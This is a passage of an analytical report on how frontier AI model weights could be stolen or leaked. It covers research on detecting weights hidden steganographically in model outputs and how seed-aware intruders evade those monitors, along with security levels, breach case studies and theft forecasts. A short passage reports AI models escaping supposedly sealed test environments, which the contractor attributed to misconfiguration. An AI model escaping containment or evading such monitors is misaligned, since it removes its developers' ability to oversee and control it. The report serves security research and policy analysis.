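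A cap is also harder to apply to a public service than to a research team. Brown and colleagues describe a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users. Its output is 3 terabytes a day, so a cap of 10 gigabytes would cover only about 330,000 users. A large provider would have to set separate limits for many groups of servers, and a thief who got into several groups could take part of the weights from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

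Other technical defences have had mixed results. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They had more success with forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a copy existed. The marks survived modest further training, but the researchers did not test deliberate removal. A watermark may help a developer recognise a stolen model and find out where the breach occurred, but it cannot prevent the theft.

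### Detecting weights hidden in a model's answers

A provider can block unusual traffic from its servers, but it has to let the model's answers through. An intruder who controls a server could therefore hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. Two recent papers, each co-written by an Anthropic employee, test ways to detect this.

The method relies on the fact that a model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted machine with the same model, request and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. An intruder who changes the wording to carry hidden data will cause extra mismatches. Some mismatches occur without an intruder, because small rounding differences between machines can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied.

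In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data an intruder could hide among these innocent differences. For a model with 30 billion parameters, their detector reduced the usable share of the traffic to under 0.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a server sends about one terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

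Rinberg and colleagues classify weight theft by speed. A very fast leak may finish before anyone can react, while one that takes days or weeks gives the developer time to intervene. If a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it finishes. Their detector forces an intruder either to move quickly and probably get caught, or to move slowly and get an old model. They present the detector as a step from SL3 towards SL4 and a foundation for SL5.

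A year later Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first suspicious token will therefore eventually flag an honest server. In their tests the 2025 detector, set up this way, gave a false alarm on every honest stream of responses and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. The comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier paper left operators to decide how to combine evidence over time.

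Their own monitor adds up weak evidence across many responses. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 per cent, however long it runs, as long as the requests, the model and the software stay as they were during calibration. On four models it caught every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms.

An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can change only tokens that were close choices, where innocent mismatches also occur. On one model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detected every such attack that carried about 0.026 bits per token, but on another they detected none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits. The monitor struggled on two of the four models tested. Both use a mixture of experts, as does Kimi K3, but four models are too few to show that this design is responsible.

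At 0.03 bits per token, sending one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens of output, and a file 16 times smaller would still take about 17 trillion. But a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, and the key could be valuable to a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that monitoring can limit this channel but not close it, because a server has to send responses. Both papers tested models much smaller than the leading ones, and neither involved a real intruder.

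### Whether anyone can keep a state out

People who say that states will get the weights anyway often rely on the *impossibility claim* that nobody can keep a file in use from a determined state. Substantial evidence supports this claim. Intruders have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which took security seriously. Nevo and colleagues give a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of gaining digital access to a network with no outside connection, the kind of isolation SL5 relies on. They also wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers.

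Defenders of secrecy usually mean something weaker, that good protection makes most such attempts fail within a stated period. This can be called the *cost-raising claim*. Under one definition, security is "state-proof" if even a Chinese effort to steal the weights that ranked among the country's three most important cyberattacks of the year would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Those who use this definition think it would require roughly SL5.

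The two claims are compatible. A defence with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of failing within two years can't be relied on to stop a determined state. If the risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of a theft would be between 41 and 67 per cent, so the pessimist would be right that the file is never safe. But the same rate gives a chance of only about 2 to 4 per cent in any four-month period, and four months is Epoch's average for how far open models trail closed ones. A thief who succeeds in the eighth year gets a model that open models have probably long since surpassed.

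The impossibility claim is therefore not enough to show that release adds little harm. By the earlier formula, if a state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights, release adds at least 80 per cent of the harm the state could do with the model. The claim also does not apply to attackers below the top class. If a developer can keep out criminals but not China's highest-priority operation, its security still limits who gets the weights.

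Some security practitioners deny that 80 per cent protection for two years is achievable. They doubt that RAND's measures would be enough against an attacker of that kind, and they expect that no laboratory would adopt measures that would be. RAND's own experts disagreed even more widely. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Nobody has tested an SL5 system against such an attack, so the 80 to 90 per cent is a target that may not be reached.

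The definition also favours the defender because it covers only one attacker. If three capable states each had a 15 per cent chance over two years, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 39 per cent. If only one succeeded, the other two would still not have the weights unless the thief shared them.

### What SL5 would cost

Under RAND's proposals for SL5, a laboratory would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except where the model serves customers. Rules would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room, and everyone with physical access would work under supervision. The laboratory would use only software and hardware that it had made itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. If fixing a critical production fault required connecting an outside device to the isolated network, the laboratory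 would delay the fix to protect security.

These rules would slow everyday research. Researchers adapt their tools constantly, share unfinished code and examine a model's internals when something goes wrong, and all of this would take longer on an isolated network. RAND does not estimate the total delay, but it reports that the most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those its experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

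Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 reduced a laboratory's research speed by a quarter. Twelve months of work would then take 16, a delay as long as the average lead over open models. A competitor with weaker security could move ahead in the meantime, and a spy could steal the competitor's model instead. This is why sceptics expect laboratories to adopt something less demanding and call it equivalent. For the same reason, a laboratory would probably find SL5 much harder to justify if its rivals did not have to meet the same standard.

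Isolation also protects the ideas and methods behind a model. RAND has since extended its framework to cover these, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five security levels. An employee can memorize an idea and leave with it, so a cap on outgoing data is much less useful for protecting methods than for protecting weights.

Part of the delay may be avoidable. RAND thinks better interfaces would let more people work with a model without being able to copy it, and recommends developing specialised hardware that holds the weights and returns only the model's outputs. Nevo and colleagues warned in 2024 that the critical measures against the strongest attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy, so a laboratory that started that year would have them around 2029.

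## The record of security at frontier laboratories

The public evidence about how well leading laboratories protect their models ranges from a criminal trial to informal guesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have often accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, but few thefts of the weights themselves are known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article in French translation. The true number may be higher, since a theft can go unnoticed.

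### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding carried out the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card, but the department does not list weights among them.

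Published figures for the size of the theft differ because they count different things. The US Department of Justice alleged in its February 2025 indictment that Ding had taken more than 1,000 confidential files. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that he uploaded more than 14,000 pages in total, and that the government claimed 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own Google account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, 21 May 2022. Google had software that looked for confidential documents leaving the company, but it relied on details such as the author's name and the folder a document came from, which copying and pasting removed. Google's software also records six million uploads and downloads a day, which made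 the search harder.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, and the team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video call. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his own start-up, Zhisuan. He had left his badge with an intern, who swiped it to make it look as if he was in the office. Google could have found from its records that his laptop was in China, but nobody compared them with the badge data.

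Ding was exposed in late December, when someone outside Google told the company about a presentation he had given to investors in Beijing. In it he claimed to have experience building Google's computing platform and offered to replicate it. Google suspended his access within about an hour. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing and more than 19 months after the first upload.

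On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

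The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

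In the passage of his ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding's talks with a state-owned company in Shanghai and his application to a government talent programme came later in 2023. As the verdict stands, the case shows that an insider stole the files but doesn't establish that he did so for a state.

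It is also unclear whether anyone else used the files. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anybody. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that someone could use them to replicate even part of Google's system.

Weights would have been harder to remove in the same way. At a rough guess of one megabyte per page, the 14,000 pages Ding took over about a year came to 14 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of the size of Kimi K3. A cap on outgoing data that blocked a copy of a large model might never have affected him. The case is better evidence about how well Google watched its employees. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, called the company's work on insider threats "horrific".

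### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so there is no sign that any weights were stolen.

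In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the breach but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and no information about customers or partners had been stolen. The public learned of the breach from journalists more than a year later. Other companies may have made similar decisions about breaches that never reached the press.

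### Unauthorised access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it considered the model too dangerous in cyberattacks to release more widely. A small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials.

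The group still had to find the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they guessed its online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They had learned the naming pattern from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The intrusion combined two of RAND's nine categories of attack, misused credentials and a compromised supplier, and neither required much technical skill.

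Nothing in these reports suggests that the group took weights. They could send requests to Mythos as a customer would, and Anthropic could end that access. Bloomberg's source said they also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks such as building websites. The Decoder describes this as harmless testing, but Tom's Hardware describes it as an attempt to avoid detection by Anthropic. If Tom's Hardware is right, a company that looks for suspicious requests may overlook an intruder who makes ordinary ones.

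The evidence for a more recent incident is thinner. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a machine-written summary of other reporting, describes how researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had shut off the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached source code or weights.

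In this case and in the 2023 breach at OpenAI, outsiders reached the systems that staff use for everyday business but apparently not the ones that hold the models. This is consistent with the companies protecting their weights with additional layers of security. But the evidence that the intruders did not reach the models comes from the companies or from people who knew about the incident, and no outside investigator has publicly confirmed it.

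Laboratories have also had trouble containing their own AI agents. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. However, The Next Web reports that the testing contractor blamed the Anthropic case and a similar one at Meta on a misconfigured environment rather than an escape.

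### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that links a model's security to how dangerous the model is. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard from its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said then that it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data like those RAND recommends.

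As Anthropic defined it in May 2025, ASL-3 was meant to protect weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against state programmes that target the company specifically. A laboratory could therefore meet the standard and still lose its weights to the kind of attacker that Zuckerberg's 2024 letter describes. Anthropic chose to exclude these state programmes because it did not think that models at this level would add much to what such states can already do.

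OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends, but does not require, higher security levels for more dangerous capabilities. It takes these levels from RAND, which makes them easier to compare with RAND's list of attackers.

Outsiders can check little of this. Large AI companies hold ordinary security certifications such as SOC 2, for which an auditor checks whether a company has and follows the controls it describes. The audit does not test whether those controls would stop an intelligence agency, and companies usually show the full report only to customers. Regulators have not provided the missing scrutiny. The Next Web points out that no regulator caught any of the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

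### An outside estimate

Lisa Thiergart gave the most direct public estimate of how secure the laboratories are in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years.

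A laboratory that has reached SL2 but not SL3 cannot count on stopping crime syndicates or insiders like Ding. Thiergart said that the laboratories were not protected against a state that made them a priority target and were not on track to have SL5 available.

She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. RAND rules it out at SL2, so her remark suggests that some laboratories had not fully met even that level.

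The estimate is informal. Thiergart said that it was her own assessment and that no company states its level publicly, and she did not explain how she reached it. She also leads an effort to persuade laboratories to spend more on security, so she has some reason to stress the weaknesses in their security. By late 2026 the estimate was about a year and a half old. Laboratories may have improved their security in that time, but their models have also become more valuable to steal.

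Thiergart thinks progress is slow because the methods governments use to protect secrets would not work at an AI company. Governments restrict work to citizens with security clearances and divide information so that each person knows only a part. But a very high proportion of the technical staff at AI companies are not American citizens, and many may be impossible to replace. Clearances also take too long, and strictly dividing information would reduce productivity too much. Leading engineers also don't want to move to remote sites beside the data centres. She would rather adapt government methods where possible and offer companies incentives, such as cheaper electricity for those that reach a given level of security.

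She also thinks that security would still matter if China caught up and published most of its models, because of the risk of sabotage. Once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, a rival could secretly damage a model or its training data, and a laboratory that lost weeks or months might never recover. Open release does not reduce that danger, so even someone who fully accepts the theft argument has a reason to want better security.

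### Questions from Congress

On 29 April 2026 the Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked each company whether it believed it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They asked for answers by 26 May. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter.

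They also asked how many people have privileged access to the weights and how that number has changed. The answers would show how far each company's number is from the low tens that some of RAND's experts insisted on.

The senators wrote that stealing weights is more like taking a finished product than taking a blueprint. But their main example of Chinese espionage was the Ding case, in which the stolen files were much closer to blueprints. They wrote this four months before Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions.

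On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and details of their defences. According to Alper, who saw the letters, Khanna warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, while theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. He therefore disagrees with the theft argument's second premise, that states are the actors who matter most.

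None of the five companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Khanna belongs to the House minority and cannot by himself compel them to answer.

Full answers would still leave out every attempt the companies had missed or misunderstood. If Khanna had asked Google in mid-December 2023 about trade secret theft, the company could honestly have described Ding as an employee who had uploaded 66 files and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential ones.

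## Estimates of the probability of weight theft

Published estimates of the chance that someone will steal or leak a leading model's weights range from 1 to 65 per cent, but the forecasters were answering different questions. Some considered any theft before 2030, while others counted only a theft that the victim announced within months, or one by a particular thief.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate most AI research in 2027. The forecast estimates how well the leading American and Chinese developers, which the scenario calls OpenBrain and DeepCent, protect their models up to December 2027. In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model, in early 2027.

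Dean adds a time limit to RAND's security levels. A laboratory reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. An attacker who made six independent two-month attempts in a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would still have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

In December 2024, Dean put startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at security level 2, assuming that about 1,000 of a company's employees could work with weights in their daily research. Google might have been at level 3. In the forecast, OpenBrain reaches level 3 by the end of 2026, largely by restricting fast connections out of its data centres. Level 3 is not meant to stop states, so the theft a few months later follows fairly directly from the timetable. OpenBrain then reaches level 4 by August 2027 and level 5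 by December, with extensive government help.

One of the inputs, model size, may already be out of date. Dean expected the leading model to take up 8 terabytes at the end of 2026. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. Developers of closed models do not publish their models' sizes, but if those models are about as large as Kimi K3, a thief has only about a fifth as much data to move as Dean expected.

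Dean gives no probability for the theft, which is an event in a fictional scenario. The scenario's writers thought it a toss-up whether China would steal later models too. Dean also adjusted some expert opinion to fit the scenario's fast pace. Ten participants in a forecasting session in January 2025 saw a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole weights in 2027, the American government would learn of it within a month, and a 41.5 per cent chance that the very large computing cluster Stargate, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. In the forecast, the government does find out within a month, and the leading American developer reaches SL5 at the end of 2027.

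### Polls and forecasting sites

Dean also reports a poll from a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. This means that 78 per cent of respondents thought a theft likely, not that they put its probability at 78 per cent. All 21 could have put it at 55 per cent, or at 95 per cent. People who attend such a workshop probably worry about theft more than most, though they may also know more about the laboratories.

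The median probability for *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, was 65 per cent in late December 2024, from only six forecasters. The question covers any theft or leak before 1 January 2030, so as worded it would include the theft in 2029 of a model that had been obsolete for years.

The play-money prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* on Manifold stood at 41 per cent on 9 May 2026. It resolves to yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. A theft that the company missed or kept secret would not count. It is unclear whether a theft by an employee who carried the weights out on a disk would count.

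Automated traders who commented on this market put the probability at 18 and about 25 per cent. They pointed out that thieves would have to succeed and take weights rather than other data, and that the company would then have to admit the theft. A single bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent, so very little play money, and probably little thought, went into the 41 per cent price.

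Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...* is an even thinner market, which stood at 50 per cent in December 2025 after three people had traded. Markets on the site often start at 50 per cent, so this may be little more than a starting value. It is also hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecast of a 65 per cent chance of any theft or leak before 2030, because that would leave only 15 per cent for all other cases, including those in which only China, a criminal group or an employee took weights.

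Two other Metaculus questions concern single cases. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* gave a 7 per cent chance that the AI agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be confirmed to have taken OpenAI weights. On *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that a leak or hack would make Meta's OPT-175B public by 2023, and it did not happen.

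| Source | Event | Thief | Period | Date and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Theft of the leading American developer's best model | China | Early 2027 | April 2025, scenario | Happens in the story, no probability |
| Poll in Dean | Theft of frontier weights from an American company | A state | Before 2030 | November 2024, 27 workshop participants | 78% agree that it will most likely happen |
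| Metaculus | Theft or leak of any frontier laboratory's weights | Anyone | Before 2030 | December 2024, 6 forecasters | 65% |
| Manifold | One of four companies discloses a cyberattack that it believes took proprietary weights | Anyone | Before 2027 | May 2026, play-money market | 41% |
| Manifold | Public attribution of a theft of frontier weights | A Russian actor | Before 2030 | December 2025, play-money market with 3 traders | 50% |
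| Metaculus | Confirmation that the Hugging Face attackers took OpenAI weights | A swarm of AI agents | Before 2027 | September 2026, 14 forecasters | 7% |
| Metaculus | Public availability of OPT-175B through a leak or hack | Anyone | By 2023 | 2022, 57 forecasters | 1%, did not happen |

Only the Berkeley poll and the 65 per cent Metaculus forecast are roughly comparable. They were made within six weeks of each other and cover the same period, and any theft that met the poll's wording would also satisfy the Metaculus question. Their results are consistent, since most respondents to the poll thought a state theft more likely than not. But the Metaculus question also covers criminals, insiders and leaks, so the chance of theft by a state could be well below 65 per cent. The 41 per cent figure is not comparable with either because it depends on disclosure as well as theft.

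### Warnings without a number

Many specialists describe the laboratories as vulnerable without estimating a probability. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants at a meeting said many laboratories still have security closer to that of a university or a startup. The participants considered the laboratories vulnerable to outside intruders, insiders and undetected theft. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, takes a similar view in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He is more hopeful about fixing the problem, which he thinks needs no new fundamental science.

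Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that its protection does not aim to stop about ten other groups with state-level resources, besides the targeted state programmes that ASL-3 already excluded in 2025. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", including anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights and people who can request temporary access. Anthropic wrote that defending against such insiders and capable state attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

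These statements are good evidence that a capable state could steal weights if it tried hard enough, but weaker evidence of how often states will succeed. That also depends on how highly states prioritize weights among their targets and how many attempts fail.

### How little the record rules out

None of the incidents in the previous section involved a confirmed theft of weights. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how much reassurance a clean record can give. Suppose that disclosed thefts occur at an average rate of *r* a year at each laboratory. The chance of seeing none in *N* laboratory-years is

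e^(−*rN*)

If disclosed thefts occur at a constant rate of *r* per laboratory per year, the probability of seeing none in *N* laboratory-years is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on *r* is about 3 ÷ *N*. Five years without a disclosed theft at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make 15 laboratory-years, which gives an upper bound of about 0.2 disclosed thefts per laboratory per year, or one every five years. A much lower rate, such as one a century, would fit the record even better.

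The laboratories may also miss thefts or keep them secret. If only one theft in four becomes public, the bound on actual thefts rises fourfold to 0.8 a year. Nobody knows the true fraction. The 46.9 per cent in Dean's smaller poll concerns only whether the American government finds out quickly, and the government might not make the theft public.

Whether a theft is discovered also depends on what the thief does with the model. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* points out that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state published it or sold access. For example, the developer could train the model to react to a secret phrase. This does not help if an intelligence service runs the model on its own machines, so the private thefts that matter most to the argument about open release are also the hardest to detect.

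The public evidence supports a count of zero confirmed thefts of closed weights from these three laboratories. If the count includes any loss of control over a leading model, it is at least one and arguably two, because of the irreversible leaks that RAND had counted by 2024. The next table shows how the bound changes with the count.

| Known cases in 15 laboratory-years | Upper bound per laboratory per year if every case becomes public | Upper bound if one case in four becomes public |
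|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are only a rough guide. If the leaked models came from other developers, the total should also include those developers' years, which would lower the bounds.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratories are alike, that thefts are independent and that the rate stays constant. A constant rate is doubtful because the models are much more valuable now than they were five years ago. Disclosure can also be slow. The public learned of the 2023 breach at OpenAI more than a year later. Excluding the last two years, when thefts may not yet have been disclosed, leaves only nine laboratory-years and raises the bound for zero cases from 0.2 to 0.33.

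The same reasoning provides a check on the 41 per cent at Manifold. With just under eight months of 2026 left, that price implied about 0.2 disclosed thefts a year at each of the four companies. The market had already been open for about two and a half years without a disclosed theft, which would happen only about 14 per cent of the time at that rate. The price therefore looks high, although the record does not rule it out.

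### Theft while a model still leads

Even a modest yearly risk becomes large if one waits long enough. If a laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of losing weights in any year, the chance over three years is

1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent

(A rate of 0.2 thefts a year strictly means an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft in a year, and a 45 per cent chance over three years.) The first calculation also gives the chance that at least one of three such laboratories loses weights in a single year, if the risks are independent. This combined chance may matter more to a spy agency, which can use whichever leading model it can get.

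A stolen model loses most of its value once open models catch up, so a prediction that a model "will be stolen eventually" needs a deadline. Epoch puts the average time to catch up at four months, and Astral Codex Ten estimates about six. The next table compares the probability of theft during a model's time in the lead with the probability over longer periods.

| Chance of theft per year | 4 months | 6 months | 3 years | 10 years |
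|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 7% | 11% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 21% | 29% | 88% | 99.9% |

The 65 per cent forecast on Metaculus for a theft before 2030 comes to about 19 per cent a year, or 10 per cent in any six months, if the risk is spread evenly over five years. These figures cover every model, old or new, that any frontier laboratory has kept. Someone could therefore accept the forecast and still expect any particular model not to be stolen while it leads.

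These short-term figures may be too low, partly because the period of risk starts before release, while laboratories are using new models internally. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that theft of these internal models is the real danger to American interests. If a laboratory keeps a model to itself for three months and then leads for another six, a 20 per cent yearly risk of theft becomes 15 per cent over the nine months.

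A more serious problem is that thefts may not be independent. An intruder with undetected access to a laboratory's network, or an intelligence agency with a well-placed employee there, could copy each new model soon after training ends. The chance that a model is stolen while it still leads the field would then be close to the chance that someone already has such access, and public information isn't enough to determine whether anyone does.

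### Why investors still pay for training

OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025, perhaps because investors consider weight theft unlikely. If theft were nearly certain, training a leading model might look like a poor investment, since a developer would spend billions on weights that rivals could soon steal at far less cost. If investors do think theft is unlikely, their view is some evidence against high estimates of its probability. But they may know little about security, and other explanations for the investment fit just as well.

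A thief may have trouble competing with the developer. Serving a large model to millions of people takes many advanced chips, and Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. According to the background note to Manifold's question about Russia, the country cannot produce such chips itself. A thief also lacks the developer's customers, most of whom would not knowingly buy access to a stolen model. Offering the model openly would also make it easier to recognise.

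Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the next one. If a developer earns most of its revenue from a model in the first several months and then replaces it, a theft in the eighth month costs the developer little. If the chance of theft is 50 per cent each year but a theft reduces revenue by only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 2.5 per cent, which would hardly put off an investor who hopes for rapid growth. Developers that publish their weights also find funding, so a company can evidently attract investment without exclusive access to its model.

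Investors would also bear only part of the damage. If an army used a stolen model to break into hospitals or power grids, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. An investor could therefore expect a theft, consider it a serious danger to the public and still find the model worth funding. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting identified misaligned incentives and liability rules as one of the main gaps in governance.

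## How often stolen or restricted code and models become public

Stolen weights do not become public unless someone publishes them. The chance that a theft ends with everyone having the weights is therefore a product of two probabilities:

chance of a public leak = chance of theft × chance that the thief publishes

If thieves have a 50 per cent chance of taking a model and one thief in ten publishes the weights, the public has a 5 per cent chance of getting them. People who say that closed models will get out anyway often argue that theft is likely and then treat publication as certain. The available forecasts barely distinguish theft from publication. For example, the Metaculus question with a forecast of 65 per cent counted both thefts and leaks.

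A model can also become public without theft, if someone with permission to hold the files passes them on. Most known leaks of AI models seem to have happened this way.

### Models that leaked

On 6 October 2022, an intruder broke into the online code repositories of NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to text and image generators, and stole the image model it had launched days earlier. The model soon circulated as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, so no single website could remove it. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, complained in a takedown notice that one GitHub user had distributed "our model and development code" for the second time. The model was a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. It was good at anime-style drawings but was not among the most capable AI systems of its time.

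Many more people had access to Meta's first LLaMA model before it leaked. Meta offered it on 24 February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. A week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and torrents spread quickly. People kept rehosting the files despite takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The poster probably had approved access or got the files from someone who did, but nobody has publicly established who it was.

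Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak of Meta's language model the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta reported that the model's largest version, with 65 billion parameters, performed about as well as the best models Google and DeepMind had described in 2022. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

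On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the files of a Mistral model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built it from Llama 2 so that it could start work with a few selected customers. The main training had finished in September 2023, so the model was about four months old. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

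"Miqu", as users called the model, was close to the frontier on some measures. VentureBeat reports that it approached GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The Decoder reports that in early tests it usually equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and sometimes beat the company's paid Mistral Medium. But these were quick tests by enthusiasts, and GPT-4 was already ten months old.

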